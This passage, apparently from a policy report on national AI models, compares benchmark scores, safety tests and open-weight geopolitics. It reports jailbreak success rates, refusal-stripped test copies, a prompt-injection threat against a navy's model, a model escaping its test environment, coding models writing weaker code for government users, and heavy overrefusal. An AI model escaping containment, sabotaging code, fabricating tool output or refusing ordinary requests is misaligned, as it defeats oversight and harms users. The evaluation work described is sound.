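| Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | Norwegian | 61.39 | 95.05 | 62.38 |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX, Thailand) | Thai | 45.82 | 72.69 | 47.14 |
| Exaone3-7.8B (LG, South Korea) | Korean | 44.83 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| HyperClovaX (Naver, South Korea) | Korean | 71.72 | 87.59 | 37.93 |
| Mistral-123B (France) | French | 95.24 | 98.10 | 81.90 |
| Qwen2-7B (Alibaba, China) | Chinese | 85.32 | 81.65 | 45.87 |

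Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o. The Swedish and Thai developers built their models by training Llama 3 further, and neither model beat the original. The Swedish model answered one fewer of the 101 Norwegian questions correctly than Llama 3 did, so the extra training seems to have made no difference on this test. The Thai model got the same score on the Norwegian questions as the Swedish model.

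Both Korean companies trained mainly on large collections of Korean text, and their models did better. Exaone beat every other small model on the Korean questions. A later 32-billion-parameter version scored 75.19 percent, slightly above a Llama model more than twice its size. How much a model learned from text in the language appears to matter more than where its developer is based.

The Norwegian result is a poor test of how well a model answers questions about its own country, because the model tested was Swedish. Chae and colleagues chose AI Sweden's model because it officially supports Norwegian. They first considered the Finnish Viking models, which had not been properly trained to follow instructions and answered only about 30 percent of the Norwegian questions correctly.

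Across all ten models, the average score was 77.33 percent in the developer's home language and 64.95 percent in the others. If home language made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.108). The comparison also does not adjust for difficulty. Every model scored well on the English questions, and the American models' English scores count as home results, which raises the home average.

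### Ratings by native speakers

To test whether answers read naturally, which exams can't measure, the researchers also asked 15 native speakers, two or three per language, to rate answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The questions were about everyday situations such as table manners and greetings. GPT-4o scored 5.0 for fit with Norwegian culture. The Nordic model scored 1.8, lower than the Llama model it was based on, which scored 2.9.

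Typhoon's further training had not added knowledge, but it had made the model's Thai answers much more readable, a benefit that the exam did not show. Typhoon was rated 3.0 for fluency in Thai, while Llama 3 was rated 1.0, the lowest possible mark. HyperClovaX was about as fluent in Korean as GPT-4o, at 4.5 against 4.4. But HyperClovaX and Exaone both got a basic custom wrong, advising guests at a Korean wedding to wear traditional dress, which guests do not normally do.

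Each language had only two or three raters, and their agreement was only fair to moderate, so differences of half a point mean little. The main models also all date from 2024.

### What Apertus knows about Switzerland

Newer results for Apertus are more favourable, though it trails other models on knowledge of Switzerland. Xu and colleagues, who developed Apertus, wrote a multiple-choice test of Swiss knowledge, SwitzerlandQA, and ran it in five languages. The 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 scored 69.8 percent, behind Llama 3.3 70B at 74.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B at 74.3 and Google's Gemma 4 31B at 77.8. The developers have not yet released the questions, so outsiders can't check them, but the test is unlikely to favour Apertus, because three other models scored higher on it.

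Apertus comes closer to the other models on Swiss questions than on general ones. It trails Gemma 4 by 14 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and by 8 points on SwitzerlandQA. Its training seems to have given it more Swiss knowledge than its general ability would predict, but not enough to catch up with much stronger models.

Translation into Romansh is the clearest success. Romansh has several written varieties, and the Swiss team gave version 1.5 special training in them. In a blind evaluation, team members and their professional contacts scored translations from German into the Sursilvan variety out of 100.

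| Model | German to Sursilvan | English to Bernese German | English to Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 77.1 | 34.2 | 73.8 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.8 | 35.0 | 72.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 3.5 | 15.0 | 85.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 5.0 | 71.3 |

The raters did not see Gemma's translations, but the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model also beat Gemma 4 31B in Sursilvan, by 62.2 to 45.5, on an automatic score of overlap with a reference translation. For Dutch, which has far more text online, the European model EuroLLM was clearly better. A national model is therefore most useful for languages that larger developers have neglected.

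The same model became much worse at some other languages. Its automatic score for translating English into Serbian in Cyrillic fell from 54.9 in version 1.0 to 8.2. This score counts matching characters, and the Croatian result barely moved, so the model may just have switched to the Latin alphabet, which would still fail readers who need Cyrillic.

Apertus is also unreliable as a source of facts. On short questions about real people, places and things, the larger version 1.5 model answered 23.3 percent correctly, invented an answer to 59.6 percent and declined the rest. Version 1.0 did slightly better, with 27.4 percent correct. Version 1.5 is much better at identifying made-up names as unfamiliar, which the smaller model now does 87.1 percent of the time, up from 27.0 percent. Users would still be wise to check its answers about real but obscure subjects, such as a little-known Swiss village.

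### Attempts to get past refusals

To test safety, Chae and colleagues wrote ten requests that a model should decline, two each on crime, abuse, hatred, self-harm and the defence of historical wrongs. They gave the models each request on its own, then combined it with each of 75 ready-made texts designed to get past refusals, which made 750 combined attempts per model.

| Model | Plain requests answered, out of 10 | Attack success rate over 750 attempts |
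|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 1 | 34.0% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | 5 | 70.8% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | 1 | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0 | 32.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 2 | 73.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 1 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 61.5% |
| Mistral-123B | 2 | 56.8% |

The paper contrasts Llama 3 with models from smaller, mainly domestic companies, for which it reports rates of 32.2 to 73.6 percent. But the lowest and highest of those rates are for models from Alibaba and Mistral, which both have users around the world. The models from LG, SCBX and AI Sweden range from 34.0 to 70.8 percent, still at least twice the rate for Llama3-8B.

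The Nordic model answered five of the ten plain requests, while Llama3-8B answered none. This result is in some ways the most worrying for users, because they mostly ask for things directly. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. Typhoon failed only once, which could easily be chance.

The 750 attempts provide less evidence than 750 varied attempts would, because they all use the same ten requests and one method of attack. The printed requests are in English, so the results reveal little about how Typhoon responds to harmful requests in Thai. The table also omits GPT-4o and HyperClovaX, the models that knew most about Norway and Korea, so it doesn't show whether they were also safe.

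### How language training weakens refusals

A developer can damage a model's refusals without training it on harmful documents. Models usually learn to refuse late in training, from a small share of the examples. When another team then trains the model on Thai text, the software adjusts the weights only to reduce the model's errors on that text. It can therefore keep a change that makes the model slightly better at Thai even if the same change makes it worse at refusing. Training on example conversations can do more damage, since nearly all of them show an assistant doing what the user asked.

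The usual remedy is to include refusals in what the training measures:

L = L_language + k × L_refusal

L is the total loss that training tries to reduce, L_language is the error on the new language material, and L_refusal is the error on examples where the model should decline. The number k sets how much L_refusal counts toward the total, so if k is zero, training does nothing to preserve the model's refusals.

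A model trained on examples of refusals only in English may refuse the same requests less reliably in Thai. Examples written by Thai speakers can also cover local slurs, scams and medicines that a translated English collection would lack. The examples should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, or the model may learn to decline anything containing certain words.

Chae and colleagues did not test a version of Typhoon or the Nordic model with such examples added, so their study can't show how well the remedy works. It also doesn't fully establish how much the teams' training weakened refusals. The researchers used Meta's finished Llama 3 assistant as the baseline, but did not specify whether the Thai and Swedish teams started from that version or from one that had not yet been taught to refuse. If the teams used the earlier version, there were no refusals to lose, and the high failure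 rates reflect how little safety training they added. The researchers found no documented safety measures for either model. Users face the same risk in both cases, but a team that started from the earlier version would have to teach refusals from scratch instead of preserving existing ones.

The records of Apertus 1.5 show that the later stages of training can greatly change how often a model refuses requests. The first stage of post-training used 3.7 million example conversations, of which about 16,000, or 0.4 percent, were refusals. After that stage, the 8-billion-parameter model declined 3.6 percent of a set of English requests that are mostly harmless but resemble harmful ones. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it declined 79.0 percent, and the finished model declines 81.5 percent. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the rate of needless refusals is lower.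 But in a health service, this model might still refuse to answer ordinary questions about overdoses.

### Safety scores for Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded using HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, which they presented both directly and in disguises written by people. They also measured how often the models produced toxic text when continuing provocative passages in seven languages, and tested for social bias.

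| Model | HarmBench attack success (lower is better) | Toxicity in seven languages (lower is better) | Bias test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2 | 4.7 | 65.2 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5 | 7.9 | 67.6 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9 | 3.7 | 68.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21.0 | 7.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 | 3.9 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 6.3 | 72.0 |

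Version 1.5 resists attacks somewhat better than version 1.0 and shows less bias, but its toxicity score in several languages is nearly twice as high. The smaller model complied with only 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests but 31.5 percent of disguised ones, so its safeguards work fairly well unless a user is determined to get around them. It also failed 38.0 percent of the time on a test that pairs harmful requests with images, compared with 18.0 percent for Gemma 4 12B.

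Alibaba's model did best on HarmBench and Meta's did worst. In the Seoul study, Alibaba's larger model had failed about four times as often as Meta's. The two tests use different attacks, so their percentages are not comparable, but the reversal suggests that a developer's record with one model is a poor guide to the next. The Swedish and Thai results of 2024 may likewise be a poor guide to national models as a group.

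### Testing by hand and by outsiders

Apertus's developers also had testers question every release candidate by hand, and the results could have blocked publication. The testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. For malicious uses such as weapons, they also questioned copies of the model that the team had altered to stop them refusing requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. These copies wrote realistic-looking weapons recipes, but none of the recipes gave enough information to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is already on the web. The weapons tests left out biological and nuclear weapons, which the team considered too hard to make at home and not a main concern for a model of this size.

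Several of the problems appeared only in Serbian. In the other four languages, the models generally warned users about harmful health advice and nearly always rejected the premise when a tester asked about a lawsuit that never happened. In Serbian they did neither reliably, and they also refused fewer requests about weapons. The developers released the models anyway, on the grounds that they handled health advice and questions about made-up lawsuits better than other widely used open-weight models.

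Three outside bodies had early access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, found the models of limited use for hacking and much less useful than other common open-weight models. Their output was too irregular for automated attacks. The army's procurement agency assessed the overall risk through its Cyber-Defence Campus, and Spiez Laboratory, the federal centre for protection against chemical, biological and nuclear threats, assessed help with weapons. Both belong to the Swiss defence ministry, so they are independent of the universities but not of the state, which paid for the model. The published report summarises the three bodies' findings only briefly and omits the test criteria, which could help attackers. The full review is available on request.

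One month before the release, another 15 organisations tried the models, mainly to see whether they worked in practice. One of them, OnPrem.ai, traced a fault in which the larger model called a program to get information and then made up the program's reply. The developers corrected it before release. Feedback from users of version 1.0 had also exposed a failure that no test had measured. The model sometimes began to repeat itself in long conversations, particularly when people switched languages.

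### Languages and harms left untested

The manual tests covered five languages, but not Romansh. Apertus has its largest advantage over rival models in Romansh, so Romansh speakers have the most reason to use it, even though the evidence of its safety is weakest for their language. The Serbian results give some reason for concern, because they show that a model can behave well in German and Italian but worse in a language with less training text. The team ran HarmBench only in English, so those results don't show whether the model is safe in Romansh.

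Some harms received little testing in any language. The developers did not finish a planned test of how the model deals with users who become attached to it. They ran manual tests on suicide and self-harm but left out the results because they were not sure the tests measured what they were meant to. They did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice, although public offices are likely to want a model for such questions.

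K2 Horizon's developers likewise left out tests of help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Part of the safety work therefore falls to whoever deploys a model. Liu and colleagues expect users of LLM-jp-4 to judge whether it suits their purpose and to have qualified people oversee professional decisions. A ministry can test a model in its citizens' languages, using questions they actually ask, and can put a separate filter in front of a model it hosts itself. A small charity or a village school may have neither the staff nor the money for that, and will probably rely on the developer's tests.

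## How open release affects competition between countries

A government that adopts a foreign model relies on a developer abroad, much as a school that adopts a national model relies on the institute that tested it. Open release changes that reliance because anyone, in a friendly country or a hostile one, can start from the published weights, data and code. This could make competition between countries milder or fiercer, depending on which of four effects is strongest.

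| Effect of open release | What should follow if the effect is strong |
|---|---|
| Shared costs: countries reuse each other's models, data and code | Institutes build on other countries' national models, and fewer train from scratch |
| Supplier influence: the maker of a popular base model gains a hold over those who build on it | Builders cluster around a few suppliers, rarely switch, and suffer when a supplier changes course |
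| Spread of methods: rivals learn from what an institute publishes | Leading developers take up techniques from national releases |
| Prestige: a national model becomes a mark of standing | More countries start projects, and governments care more about size and rank than use |

A government that saves money by adopting a foreign base model gives the supplier some influence, and may later pay for a model of its own to escape that influence.

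### Who builds on whom

Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index whose developers had named a base model by June 2026, 14 used Meta's Llama. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second, and about three-fifths of the foreign bases were American, as CNAS reported in August. Teams in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE had used Alibaba's Qwen. In Kazakhstan, the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support to the makers of the national model, AlemLLM, which reportedly has a proprietary Chinese base. That arrangement probably ties Kazakhstan more closely to its supplier than a downloaded copy of Qwen would.

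Almost no government builds on another government's model. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Pablo Chavez counted 36 uses of a base model: 14 of Llama, 7 of Mistral's models, 6 of Gemma, 5 of Qwen, 3 of Whisper (OpenAI's speech recognition model) and only 1 of any other model. The count dates from January 2026, when Apertus had been out for only four months and other teams had had little time to build on it. It also omits the reuse of data and code. But even the shared materials that the Swiss and Japanese teams relied on, such as the FineWeb web collection, came largely from companies and non-profits.

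The clustering is more consistent with supplier influence. The evidence on switching suppliers is mixed. Llama was used in 14 national projects in both January and June. Qwen was used in one national project before 2025 and in one new project each quarter of that year, and Egypt had also adopted it by mid-2026. Chavez calculated that at this pace Chinese models could account for about a quarter of new national builds by the end of 2027, though five projects are very little data for a forecast. Singapore's SEA-LION team has used base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so a country can change suppliers if it has engineers with the skills to do it.

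A supplier cannot switch off a downloaded model, so any influence has to work in other ways. In June, CNAS (2026) argued that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Communist Party leverage and carries its ideology and security flaws into foreign systems, even if Beijing does nothing further. A 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation supports part of this. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the evaluators found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did, even when run from downloaded weights and questioned in English.

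Popularity also brings a supplier more users who improve and extend its models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to better models, which lead to more adoption. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as derive from all of Meta's models. These figures show that Qwen is popular, but they are not evidence that any government has changed its policy because it depended on a base model.

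Chips give the United States more leverage over other countries than Llama does. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. A country that switches from Llama to Qwen will usually still train on American hardware.

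### From K2 Think to K2 Horizon

The UAE offers the best test of how long dependence on a base model lasts. In September 2025, MBZUAI and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out that this came only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American partners. The country was therefore buying its computing from the United States while using a Chinese base model.

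A year later, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Horizon. The published record indicates that the institute trained it from scratch. It pretrained the largest model on more text than the Swiss team used for the first Apertus, and a team starting from Qwen would have had little reason to pretrain on that scale. The checkpoints allow a more direct test, because a model that starts from random weights can barely form a sentence at its earliest checkpoints, while one that starts from Qwen writes fluently from the beginning.

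Chinese models still generated most of the examples for K2 Horizon's final fine-tuning, but this is a weaker dependence because another strong model could have generated them.

Within a year, the UAE went from adapting a Chinese model to training its own, which few other countries could do. The UAE and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to CNAS. Abu Dhabi also had teams with experience going back to the Falcon models. Uganda, which also uses Qwen, is in a very different position.

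### Which way methods travel

The worry that open release teaches rivals began with Meta's models. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a report on open weights by the US agency NTIA, warned that developers in rival countries could learn about design and training from open models. It noted that leading laboratories had already matched Llama 2 with models based on its architecture and training process.

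Since then, Chinese companies have begun to supply methods themselves. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes openness as the strategy of a fast follower, which gives up revenue to gain trust, users and recognition. American companies now build on open Chinese models. For example, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

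National institutes mostly receive methods rather than supply them. The Swiss team used a Qwen model to score answers for Apertus, and the Japanese team used one to grade web pages. A frontier company can learn little from the training of a much weaker model, though it might adopt a particular technique, such as the Swiss robots.txt filter or K2 Horizon's post-training software.

Keeping weights private doesn't stop methods and abilities from spreading. A developer needs only access to a model's service to train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, a closed American model has helped a Chinese rival more than any national institute's open model has. Just Security concludes that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine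 who leads when developers around the world keep adapting each other's models.

### A narrower supply of base models

Most national projects depend on a few companies continuing to publish good model weights, and in 2026 that became less certain. Meta withheld the weights of its new Muse Spark model, and Chavez reports that Alibaba has signalled a similar change for Qwen. Mistral is still a possible replacement, but after Poland announced its PLLuM model in February 2025, no new national project in the index chose Mistral as a base for the rest of that year.

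The Chinese government is also reconsidering open release. The Wire China (2026) recounts a Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. Moonshot nevertheless published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day early, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* notes. In October the ministry proposed export controls on the most advanced models.

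CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* treats that proposal as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed, writing that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Beijing has good reasons to hesitate. The Jamestown Foundation lists three expected benefits of open weights for Beijing: a hedge against American chip bans, more business for Chinese chipmakers, and the spread of Chinese technical standards in poorer countries.

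Model size limits the supply of usable open models as much as policy does. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, and further training would need several times more. A country with Portugal's budget could do little with it. The models that matter to such a country have roughly 8 to 70 billion parameters, and in late 2026 it could still download recent ones from both Google and Alibaba. The danger is that nobody will have released newer models of that size two years from now.

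A shortage of open weights would make national models trained from scratch more valuable. If the supply tightens, Chavez expects that institutes publishing their own weights would add to the pool that others can adapt, and that some countries that would have adapted Llama or Qwen might train from scratch instead. Another country could then base its model on Apertus or K2 Horizon, which would produce the cost sharing that the index does not yet record.

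### The American debate over Chinese models

In the United States, politicians worry that American companies have come to depend on Chinese open weights. On 29 April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives opened an inquiry into models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). They wrote first to Anysphere and Airbnb, and in July to DoorDash. In the July letter, quoted by the Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen accepted that companies had practical reasons to use these models, including lower costs and less reliance on a few proprietary providers.

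The committees' report, published on 20 November, makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want the government to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared testing and lawful access to frontier models for training. Such access would amount to legal distillation, which the companies that own those models are likely to resist.

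Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that in August, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The share may understate how common Chinese models are, because OpenRouter's records don't include models that companies run on their own servers. But OpenRouter probably attracts developers who shop around on price, which would make the share too high. Airbnb, for instance, said that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models.

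The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of use. Uren finds the report vague about specific risks, and notes that DoorDash already treats all model output as untrusted and checks model files with hashes. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, gives more detail, citing tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three out of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor. Training text could lead a coding model to write more vulnerable code for these users without anyone intending it.

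The Manhattan Institute proposes granting the leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute's researchers argue that developers who build on open models choose Chinese ones partly because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so nobody can plan for them.

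The release schedule conflicts with the evaluation, because a model that fails its evaluation will miss its release date. The Manhattan Institute concedes that the range of suitable models is narrow, because a model must be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. Regular American releases would ease the shortage of base models for other governments but leave those governments dependent on American suppliers.

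Few experts quoted in this debate support a general ban. Kyle Chan of Brookings told CNBC that banning freely available models could conflict with constitutional protections for speech, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. He and CNAS's Daniel Remler preferred setting procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made that request in December. Lawmakers writing a procurement rule would still have to decide whether a model such as Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built on Chinese weights, counts as Chinese. Regulators may not have to decide that particular case, because Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models due to geopolitical risk, according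 to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

American restrictions can also push other countries towards China. After the order that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Saif Khan, a former US official, predicted that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes him and an analyst who feared that Chinese models would spread as Huawei's equipment had through the world's telephone networks. A government that has downloaded Qwen can keep using it if Washington changes its policy. But the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese models uncritically are replacing one dependency with another.

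### Pooled work in Europe

European governments could avoid both dependencies by paying for a model together. If ten countries split the computing cost of repeating the larger Apertus training run, each would pay less than $2 million, which is under a third of the total budget for Portugal's Amália model. They would also need only one team of engineers, who are scarce.

OpenEuroLLM is the EU's main joint project to build open language models, and it has started with a small one, Prelude 9B. It has so far not replaced national projects such as Spain's ALIA, Italy's Minerva and Germany's SOOFI, all of which *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists as trained from scratch.

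Open release makes it both easier and harder for countries to pool money for a shared model. It settles the question of who owns the result, because every partner can take the weights, code and data and continue alone. But a country that contributed nothing can take them too, so each government has a reason to let the others pay. Funding the model from the common EU budget avoids this problem, since member states cannot opt out of paying for a single project. Partners also get practice for their engineers and a say in how much text each language gets, which outsiders do not. That say may be worth paying for if a government mainly wants better results in Estonian or Maltese.

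The much larger model planned by the Domyn consortium will be a better test. If member states adapt it instead of training their own, pooling will have saved them money.

### More entrants, few of them racing

More countries now have sovereign AI projects. CNAS reports that governments started 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, and that ten countries, all lower- or middle-income, joined its index for the first time. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, although cost sharing should reduce it.

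According to Chavez, projects in Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are aiming to build frontier AI models. Prestige may be part of the reason. South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and its A.X K1 model has an impressive parameter count for the modest computing used to train it.

Prestige does not seem to drive most of the growth. Forty percent of the countries in the index back a single project, and 80 percent of the new projects in early 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres. Catalonia, which launched a regional language model in 2023, is presumably trying to protect Catalan rather than overtake OpenAI. Fear of losing access is also a strong motive. An article in Lawfare (2026) argued in February that many countries were hedging against the risk that the US government might change the rules or use their dependence as leverage.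 The order against Anthropic's models came four months later, and the index's June data cover barely two weeks after it. If fear matters more than prestige, the count for the second half of 2026 should rise sharply.

### Military uses

Armed forces have their own reasons to want open weights. A ship or a field headquarters can run a downloaded model without connecting to a foreign company's servers, so the supplier cannot refuse a military request. Portugal's navy plans to use Amália for decision support. CSIS's 2024 paper *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* gives preliminary reasons to think that a varied supply of open models could benefit the US Department of Defense.

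If a navy uses an openly released model, an adversary can download the same model. The adversary can test its own copy until it finds wording that misleads the model, then plant that wording in documents or messages that the navy's system is likely to read. Private fine-tuning changes the navy's copy, but an attack that works on the public version may well still work. The armed forces therefore have a stronger reason than a civilian ministry to keep a published model away from decisions where one bad output would be dangerous.

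Ukraine, which is at war, is building its national model on Google's Gemma, so it will depend on an American base model that it can keep running but could not easily replace. Ukraine's clearest military project in the CNAS index is a defence data platform, which governments can use to prepare training data for any kind of model. France also has a defence AI programme.

NTIA warned that countries hostile to the United States could use open models in military and intelligence planning. Models from national research institutes probably add little to this danger, because a foreign army can already download stronger Chinese models.

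### Whether the leaders have changed pace

There is no good evidence that a national release has made the leading American or Chinese developers move faster or slower. They and their governments react to each other instead. The House inquiry concerned Chinese companies, and the industry letter published by Microsoft argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem at home. The spread of Chinese weights has changed which models American firms buy and what Congress discusses, but even that doesn't show that American laboratories have sped up their research.

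Release dates alone could not show whether the launch of an open model such as Apertus led a company to release its own model sooner. If the leading companies together released one notable model every two weeks on average, at random times, there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one release in the four weeks after any date, including the launch of Apertus. A researcher would need evidence that a company had brought a release forward from an earlier plan. Internal schedules or emails would be the best source, but testimony to a legislative inquiry might also work.

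Prices and customers are easier to observe. If a company cut its prices in Switzerland or the Gulf soon after a national release but left them unchanged elsewhere, the release would be a plausible cause. A shift of public contracts from a commercial service to the national model would also suggest that the release had an effect. Ticino's use of Apertus for confidential translation is a small example, but a canton's translation budget is unlikely to affect the plans of AI companies in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

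National projects might also slow the leaders by competing with them for processors, since CNAS calls chip production a binding constraint on the industry in 2026. The effect can't be large at present, because only about a tenth of the computing power for frontier AI is outside the United States and China, and most of the new national data centres will do many things besides training models.

If a national release influences frontier models, the influence will probably appear first in training methods, and K2 Horizon is the most likely source. Chinese developers often describe their training in technical reports, so researchers could look for K2 Horizon's techniques in the next reports from Moonshot and Z.ai, then test how much time those techniques save.

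## Who decides on a release, and under what law

The institute that trains a national model usually decides whether to publish its weights. That decision affects everyone who may later use them, whether a Swiss canton or a foreign navy. The government that funds the model has more influence at the start, when it decides what the model is for. The EU's AI Act sets conditions for most of these institutes but does not require them to get permission to publish. Export licensing could require it, and in 2026 both China and the United States moved to apply such licensing to AI models.

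### How institutes have decided

The decision on Apertus 1.5 is the best documented. It rested with the developers, who had promised to publish the models. They could have stopped publication over the results of their manual tests, but went ahead despite the weaker safeguards in Serbian. Three outside bodies saw the models beforehand, but early access did not give them a veto.

The LLM-jp consortium makes much of the release decision before training, because its release levels bar some datasets from public models. Liu and colleagues allow data at the fourth level only in models for internal experiments, so a team that trains on even one such dataset cannot publish the resulting model. A written rule is harder to set aside than a judgement made after an expensive model is finished. But the levels are based on what LLM-jp has permission to do with a text, not on how dangerous the text is, so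 a virology textbook under a permissive licence could be placed at the most open level.

The purposes of Amália and K2 Horizon left little room for a late decision to withhold either one. Portugal's government paid for Amália so that public bodies and companies could build on it, which would have made little sense if the consortium had kept the weights. The Institute of Foundation Models made openness the point of K2 Horizon and published the largest model without testing whether it could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

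### When one state funds, tests and regulates

A government that has paid for a model wants it to succeed, which can affect how strictly it tests the model. In Switzerland, the board that oversees the two universities helped fund Apertus, the defence ministry's experts assessed its risks, and a canton uses it. There is no sign that anyone softened a finding, but the published report leaves out the test criteria, so readers have to trust that officials were willing to criticise a prestigious Swiss project.

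The problem is sharper in the EU, where the European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and also chose the Domyn consortium to build a European model with more than 400 billion parameters. If that model is dense, it will cross the Act's main risk threshold after about 4 trillion tokens of training. The Commission would then have to decide whether a project it had selected was safe enough, and a delay would embarrass both the Commission and Domyn.

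Testers from another country would have less at stake. Britain had no investment to protect when its AI Security Institute examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ding and Anderson report that the model broke out of its testing environment, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Switzerland and Japan could test each other's models in the same way before release, at little cost.

### What the EU asks of an open model

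The AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Switzerland is outside the EU, but people in the EU can download Apertus, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count an upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. The Act's exemption for models developed solely for scientific research is unlikely to cover Apertus, which a canton and a newsroom use in their daily work. The Swiss team says it designed the release to comply with the Act's data provisions, so it evidently expected the law to apply.

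An open model gets a partial exemption only if its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, along with information about its architecture and use.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
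| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk tests, incident reports and security measures | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

An institute that releases a model's weights but keeps its training data and code secret gets the same exemption as the Apertus team, so the law gives developers little reason to publish the data and code as well.

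The copyright policy must ensure that developers respect website owners' machine-readable opt-outs, which the Swiss filter for robots.txt files was built to do. This duty may be harder for LLM-jp to meet because it selected its data to satisfy Japanese copyright law, which allows developers to train on protected works more freely than EU law does. A recital in the AI Act states that developers should follow the EU's copyright rules wherever they train their models, though recitals only guide interpretation and are not binding on their own.

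A model can also lose its exemption because of its licence terms. The guidelines don't allow bans on commercial use, which some national models have, but they do allow narrow restrictions meant to protect safety. Apertus 1.5 has an acceptable-use policy, so its lawyers would need to show that each restriction in the policy is narrow and meant to protect safety. LLM-jp avoided the question by adding no restrictions.

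Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million (nearly three times what Amália cost) or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### How much larger the next Apertus could be

The exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

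Training Apertus 1.0 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual formula. A new model trained from scratch could use 59 percent more compute before reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. How much larger that model could be depends on how its developers use the extra compute.

| Design of the successor | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B, for comparison | 70 billion | 15 trillion |
| Larger model, same amount of text | 111 billion | 15 trillion |
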